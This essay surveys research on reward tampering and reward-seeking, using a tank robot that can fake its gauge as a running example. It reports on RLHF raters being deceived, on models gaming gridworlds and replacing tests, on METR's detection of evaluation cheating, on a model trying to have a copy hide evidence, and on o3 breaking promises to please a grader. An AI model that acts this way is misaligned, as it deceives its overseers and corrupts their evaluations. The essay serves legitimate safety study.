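Suppose the evaluator initially believes the tank is full with probability 0.5, and a "full" reading from the untampered gauge raises this to 0.9. He then gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if he wants a full tank and 0.1 if he wants an empty one, so the reward is strong evidence about his goal. If the robot holds the gauge's button down and he knows it, his belief stays at 0.5. He then gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 whichever he wants, so the robot learns nothing about his goal from the reward.

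The conjecture has no proof. Cohen also acknowledges that human evaluators won't produce rewards by this procedure, although the agent assumes they do. If an evaluator doesn't know about the button, his rewards will mislead an agent that assumes he accounts for it. Once the agent knows the evaluator's goal, it gains nothing more by keeping him informed.

### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

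Feedback can also be missing. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds to the usual model a "monitor" that determines whether the agent sees its reward. The environment produces a reward at every step, but the agent may receive only a "not observable" marker. The agent's aim is still to maximise all the rewards, including those it can't see. For example, if a household robot spills water while its owner is out, nobody complains, but the spill is as bad as it would be if the owner were home.

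An agent that treats unseen rewards as zero can learn to avoid negative feedback. In one example, an agent moves between places A, B and C, and sees the reward for a move only if it chooses to be monitored. A round trip between A and B earns 2 in one direction and loses 10 in the other, for a total of -8. A round trip between B and C earns 1 and loses 1, for a total of 0, so it is the better choice. But if the agent counts unseen rewards as zero, it can ask for monitoring only on the move that earns 2, which makes the trip between A and B appear to be worth 2.

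Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling missing rewards on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal added 1 to the agent's reward, and each monitored step subtracted 0.2. One version had no other rewards, and two added penalty cells worth −10. In one of those two, the agent had to press a button to turn monitoring on or off. In the other versions, it only had to ask to be monitored.

| Treatment of a missing reward | What the agent learned |
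|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | To cross penalty cells unmonitored and turn monitoring on for the goal |
| Skip the update | To ask for monitoring at every step, and to act at random when the button had turned it off |
| Learn separate values for the task and the monitoring, then maximise their sum | The best policy, except that it got stuck in a corner in the button version |
| Learn the same two values, but put the task first | The best policy, except that it left monitoring on in the button version |
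| Predict it from rewards seen earlier | The best policy in all three versions |

The last method works because it stores the reward for each action in the environment separately from whether the agent was monitored. If the agent steps on a penalty cell once while monitored, the stored penalty also applies when it is unmonitored.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to return to every situation, every reward must be visible at least some of the time, and any reward the monitor shows must be the true one. A robot that can fake its feedback breaks the third condition. If the tank robot receives a 1 for pressing its button while monitored, the method will lead it to predict the same false reward for pressing the button while unmonitored. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the third condition might not be strictly necessary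 if the agent keeps a belief about the true reward.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) later relaxed the requirement that every reward be visible at some point. It gives an algorithm that ensures it captures the observable rewards. Where some rewards can never be observed, the algorithm converges to the policy with the best worst-case result. It learned faster than earlier algorithms in more than four dozen benchmarks. In the tank example, a robot using this algorithm would be cautious about an action that nobody can ever rate, instead of treating the lack of complaints as approval.

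### Raters who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, and training favours the behaviour they prefer. In *When Your AI Deceives You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people see only part of the behaviour they are comparing. Emmons and colleagues summarise the result as a proof that this partial view creates two risks, "deceptive inflating" and "overjustification".

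Deceptive inflating means making the rater think the result is better than it is. Suppose the tank is empty, and a rater who wants it full sees only the gauge, doesn't know about the button, and starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is full. If the robot pumps, the gauge will read "full" with probability 0.74, and the expected rating is $0.74 \times 0.9 + 0.26 \times 0.1 = 0.69$. If the robot presses the button, the gauge will certainly read "full" and the rating is 0.9. Training on these ratings therefore favours pressing the button. A reporter that simulates a human would repeat the rater's mistake.

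Overjustification means making the real result worse to avoid being underrated. Suppose the tank is full and the gauge shows it, but the rater has some doubt and gives 0.9. The robot can remove that doubt by adding a lamp that lights only when the tank is full, which lowers the real result from 1 to 0.95. The rater subtracts the 0.05 loss and gives 0.95. The lamp raises her rating but doesn't help her make any decision. A designer who looks only for false readings would miss this, because the robot hasn't deceived the rater.

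Lang and colleagues also give an example in which RLHF rewards an assistant for hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues respond with a case where a better-designed assistant would reveal them. The assistant is installing CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the installation worked and -2 if it failed.

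Without a log, running the experiment is worth $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$ on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging back on, she can wait for a success before running the experiment, which is worth 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares her goal therefore turns logging on. RLHF can reward the opposite choice because its score comes from the rater's opinion of what she saw.

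### Why a helpful assistant may still hide something

The logging case comes from Emmons and colleagues' model of partially observable assistance games. A human and an assistant act in the same world, each with their own limited observations. They share a reward function, but only the human knows it. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant sees only what the human can see, there is at least one best pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with her observations.

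Their worked example shows how private information changes this. A human has asked for a list of the CUDA versions available for installation. Of the ten versions, some are unavailable, and only some of the available ones work with her other software. The assistant knows which are compatible but can't tell her. It can only remove versions from the list, so it has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible actions, all but one of which hide something. She then picks a version and gets a reward of 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

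The best plan is for the assistant to hide every incompatible version. For example, if two of five available versions are compatible, a human who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time with the full list and every time with the filtered one. She doesn't need to know about the filtering or agree on a code beforehand, because she can pick any version she sees.

This seems to contradict the theorem that information never has negative value to a single decision-maker, but Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering the assistant's whole policy. If the human knows only that some versions are missing, she learns less from the filtered list than from the full one. But if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she learns that every listed version will work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. However, she can't tell whether a missing version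 is unavailable or incompatible. Neither list can be worked out from the other, so the filtering doesn't count as interference at the level of the policy.

The assistant never needs to interfere at this level to get the best result, because it could always switch to a more informative policy with the same effects on the world. The human could then ignore the extra information and act as before, and the pair would do just as well.

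An unlimited message channel that took no effort to use would also remove the need to filter the list, because the assistant could tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because reading messages takes time and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

Their other cases are harder to accept as help. In one, the assistant shows a human something false for her own benefit. She has to choose between two computers, and she cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips but only slightly about the brand of its processor. Both computers lack graphics chips, but the assistant makes one appear to have them so that her choice reveals what she wants. A wrong choice loses her at most 1 point, while the assistant's later choice on her behalf is worth 10.

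In another case, the human chooses between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the manual, she picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average result of 3.86. With the summary, she judges the better setting by its average value of 4 and picks it 98% of the time, for an average result of 3.93. The gain from using the summary is small and depends on this model of human error, which they haven't tested on people here.

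They also simulated a human choosing among five products. Each product has one quality that she can see and another that she can't, though the assistant sometimes can. The assistant can also hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding too many kept her from using information that only she had. When the assistant had no private information and she chose reasonably well, each product it hid made the result worse.

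A user can't always tell a helpful omission from a harmful one by looking at the screen, because leaving incompatible versions out of a list and leaving error messages out of a log both just make the output shorter. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose their interference and let users override it. For the CUDA list, the system could state that three versions are hidden and offer an option to show them.

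## Testing which goal a trained agent pursues

A designer who trains an agent on rewards or ratings, instead of writing its goal down, has to find out afterwards what that goal depends on. For example, a robot that has learned to pump whenever its tank is empty may be pursuing water in the tank or "full" readings on the gauge. Until it finds a way to fake the gauge, both goals lead it to pump.

### Why the same behaviour fits several goals

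Xu and Hubinger argue that an agent's behaviour rarely reveals which type of goal it has. They describe Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. She seems to care about the world itself, but she learns about it only through her senses. A goal on her observations would therefore also make her refuse, if it gave an extremely low value to the experience of entering the simulation. Similarly, a goal on her internal states could explain why she doesn't take drugs to change how she feels, if it gave an extremely low value to having decided to take them.

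A thermostat is much simpler than Alice, but its goal is no easier to classify. The goal could be about the temperature of the room. It could equally be about the sensor reading, because the thermostat responds only to the air around its sensor. Each reading produces exactly one internal state, so a goal about internal states fits just as well. The goal of heating when it is cold and cooling when it is hot, which depends on internal states and actions, also fits just as well.

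Xu and Hubinger suggest preferring the simplest description of an agent's behaviour. For Alice, this favours a goal about the world, because the other goals need special exceptions for virtual reality and drugs. This rule doesn't settle the thermostat's case. The simplest description may also differ from the calculation the agent performs, which a designer could discover only by looking inside the agent.

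In a very small world, behaviour can rule out a type of goal. Suppose the world consists of one switch, and an agent flips it at every step. If the agent's goal gave each position a different fixed value, the agent would leave the switch in the better one. So either the agent is indifferent between the positions, or its goal depends on more than the switch's current position.

A robot scored on water and one scored on the equivalent histories choose the same plans, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them. A test can distinguish either from a robot scored on its latest reading, because that robot will fake the gauge when it can.

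Feedback during training is ambiguous in a similar way. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on how to choose rewards for future AI systems, points out that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. If a designer penalises the tank robot whenever they see it press the button, the robot may learn either to leave the button alone or to press it only when nobody is watching.

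### What a test needs

Suppose a designer gives the robot a button that forces the gauge to read "full" and watches what the robot does. The table shows the best action for each goal when one step is left. Pumping carries a penalty of 0.2 except where stated.

| Situation | Robot scored on the reading | Robot scored on the water |
|---|---|---|
| Tank empty, robot understands the button | Presses | Pumps |
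| Tank empty, robot thinks the button does nothing | Pumps | Pumps |
| Tank empty, robot thinks the button fills the tank | Presses | Presses |
| Tank already full, robot understands the button | Presses | Waits or presses |
| Tank empty, robot understands the button, pumping costs 0.9 | Presses | Waits or presses |

Only the situation in the first row reliably separates the goals, because the robot must understand the button and each goal must favour a different action by a clear margin. In that situation, pressing beats pumping by 0.46 for the robot scored on the reading, and pumping beats pressing by 0.6 for the robot scored on the water.

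Repeating the test can't make up for a robot that misunderstands the button. Suppose the designer gives each goal a probability of 0.5, and the robot takes the action it believes is best nine times in ten and the other action otherwise. Suppose also that the robot has a 0.3 chance of believing the button does nothing. If it pumps once, the probability that it is scored on readings falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If it pumps ten times, the probability falls only to 0.23, because a robot scored on readings that believes the button does nothing would be just as likely to pump. If the designer had first confirmed that the robot understood the button, a single pump would have lowered the probability to 0.1.

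One way to confirm this is to ask the robot to predict what the gauge and a scale under the tank will show after a press. Another is to task a copy of the robot with making the gauge read "full" while the tank stays empty. The test uses a copy because rewarding the original robot for this task could teach it to fake readings.

The designer also needs a true measure of the water, one that the robot can't see or influence. A robot that wants readings may pump just as a robot that wants water would, if it expects to lose reward when someone catches it pressing.

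Finally, the test should use a way of faking the reading that training never penalised. A robot that has lost reward for pressing the button may avoid it and still hold up the float with a stick.

### Gridworlds and movable rewards

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) includes a test of this kind in a set of small games. Each game has an observed reward and may have a separate hidden measure of what the designer wanted. In the tomato-watering game, based on a suggestion by Toby Ord, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make all of them look watered, which raises its observed reward without watering the plants.

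In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the games to text and had four language models each play 100 episodes of at most 50 steps. The table shows the average scores on tomato watering, with rough estimates of the highest possible scores.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
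| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Highest possible | about 55 | about 15 |

GPT-5-mini's observed reward was almost four times its hidden reward, so the score greatly overstated how well it had watered the plants. The results don't show what the models were trying to do. Çağatan and Zhao told them nothing about the objective or the reward, to avoid hinting at the safe answer, so a model could have used the bucket without knowing its effect. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had no gap between the two rewards, but it may never have found the bucket.

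In another game, a misunderstanding looked like good behaviour. The agent has to reach a goal without avoiding a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best hidden score of the four models, but Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. After the tile shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether withholding the goal explained the poor results. In a boat-racing game, the agent should complete laps but earns reward for crossing arrows, which it can do by moving back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 without instructions and 21.96 when told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without instructions. They conclude that the missing goal wasn't the main problem, but telling Instruct the goal removed more than half of the difference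 between the two models.

*REALab* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated world in which an agent can tamper with its feedback by moving objects. As Uesato and colleagues describe it, the distance between two blocks stores the feedback's value. Pushing one block corrupts the feedback for the next step, while pushing the other corrupts it for every later step.

REALab doesn't need a special tampering button, because the agent can push these blocks like any others. But when the blocks were too far away, the agents didn't explore enough to learn that they could tamper. So leaving distant blocks alone doesn't show which goal an agent pursues. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that the blocks allow only simple changes, such as adding a constant to all later feedback. An agent can't use them to permanently raise the feedback for one chosen action.

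Too little exploration kept agents from finding the safe behaviour in Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments, whereas in REALab it kept them from tampering. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games, but not on tomato watering. In one game, a short path crosses a tile that the agent should avoid, but crossing the tile reduces the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. After training, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The models had shown no such gap before training. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the models' switch to the shortcut but didn't prevent it.

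### When a model cheats on its evaluation

For a model that writes software, the test results are the reading, and the state is whether the program works. *Reward Function Design* cites a coding example from DeepMind's MONA paper, in which a model earns points for passing tests but can replace the tests with ones that always pass. Evaluators of the latest models face the same problem, since a high score may not mean that the model did the work.

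METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallowed. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

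| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The last is far above the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

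These figures show how much cheating can distort a score, but not why the model cheated. METR thinks the cheating rate also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. A model whose goal is a high score might cheat, but so might one that misjudges what the user would accept. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, though OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

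METR was also reassured that people had detected the bad behaviour, because this suggested they would detect more serious problems too. METR would be more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence. If a model hides evidence, a low rate of detected cheating is weak evidence that it rarely cheats.

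### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to the assumption that an agent trained on reward will come to want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers "reward but no task completion" to "task completion but no reward". For a tank robot whose reward depends on the gauge, this is the choice between pressing and pumping. Turner expects most trained agents not to be reward optimisers.

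He argues that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI system whenever it puts trash in a bin. The system is probably processing information about the trash just then, so the reward strengthens its tendency to recognise trash and put it away. If the system later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. It may even have a reason not to press it, since rewarding itself for pressing would turn it into a system that no longer puts trash away.

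One reply is that training selects agents that get high reward. Turner answers that this also selects for everything that reliably correlates with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but people don't mainly pursue that aim.

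In the tank example, what the robot learns to do depends on which actions it tries during training. Suppose each trial starts with an empty tank, and the robot learns a value for each action without any model of the tank. After each trial, it moves the chosen action's value one tenth of the way towards the reward. Pumping already has a value of 0.54, and pressing starts at 0. If the robot always takes the action with the highest value, it never presses and never learns that pressing gives a reward of 1. If it chooses at random among its three actions on one trial in ten, it will press about once in thirty trials. After $n$ presses, the value of pressing is $1 - 0.9^n$, which exceeds 0.54 at the eighth press, after about 240 trials. From then on, the robot presses whenever it isn't choosing at random.

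In such cases, Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing the button would do to the agent. *Reward Function Design* makes a similar point about people who avoid an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but they judge the plan to take it by values they have already learned, which count against it. However, once an agent carries out a plan, the reward changes its learned values, so a single lapse can matter.

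Turner's essay covers only model-free policy gradients, which are training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, which plans to maximise its reward, would take control of that reward. The same applies to any system that searches for plans and rates them with its reward function. *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's claim fails even for these policy gradient methods, because training can produce a network that itself learns while it runs (meta-learning), and such a network could learn to seek reward.

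Another difficulty is that language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already reason about how to score well, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He has since said he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, partly for this reason, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

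Turner also distinguishes seeking reward from finding an unintended way to complete a task. A model may take a shortcut on a coding test because training reinforced shortcuts, without having a high score as its goal. METR's results therefore don't refute him. Anthropic found that models that had learned milder forms of cheating almost never went on to alter their own reward, which Turner counts in his favour.

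### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what a model believes will earn reward and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores it.

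What a model writes is an incomplete guide to whether it is aware of a grader or aiming its actions at one. In tests of two versions of OpenAI's o3, the models mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Anthropic also reported that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

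Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers works poorly as a test of its goal, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model's choice to follow the users' preference looked loyal to them, but its stated reason was that graders would reward it.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader had a particular preference. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI system acting on that information, because a model trained on such examples might have just copied the behaviour.

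A belief about the grader alone would leave the result ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts using them. It may have concluded that users like them too. The documents therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader liked comprehensions and users liked loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies is

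$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $p$ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions, and $q$ is how often the second copy does. Each term is the log of the odds, which can show a change even when a rate is close to 0 or 1. A positive $\Delta$ means the model follows the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified the party each model was trained to please. However, on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The original model had already favoured the grader, so a change in $\Delta$ between versions of a model is better evidence than its value for one version.

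They then tested four versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of the other parties, the results changed much less during training.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

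| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded task completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. Before it read any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded task completion. That belief therefore didn't make it less honest, but believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. A designer who saw only the honest behaviour could easily have mistaken it for a commitment to keeping promises.

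Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by tampering with the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models had learned more than just those methods.

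These results count against a strong reading of Turner's objection, since reinforcement learning made the models more responsive to what they believed would earn reward. They don't meet the stricter standard he has since proposed, which requires that a model choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, after ordinary training, and that it try to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 models acted on beliefs about a grader but didn't try to alter its signal.

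The evidence that reward-seeking rises during ordinary training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training extensively to get reliable results. If a new model showed no reward-seeking, the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might notice an implanted belief and hide their response to it.

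*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also found that a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training continued. According to a comment on the post, it is hard to find out whether such a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, because almost any question on the subject leads the model to reason at length about what its testers want it to think.

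*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests changing a different belief, about whether graders can affect the model's ability to reach its long-term goals. The designer could convince the tank robot that nobody will use the gauge's record to decide whether to replace the robot. If it had faked readings only to avoid replacement, it should stop, whereas a robot that wanted "full" readings for their own sake would still press the button.
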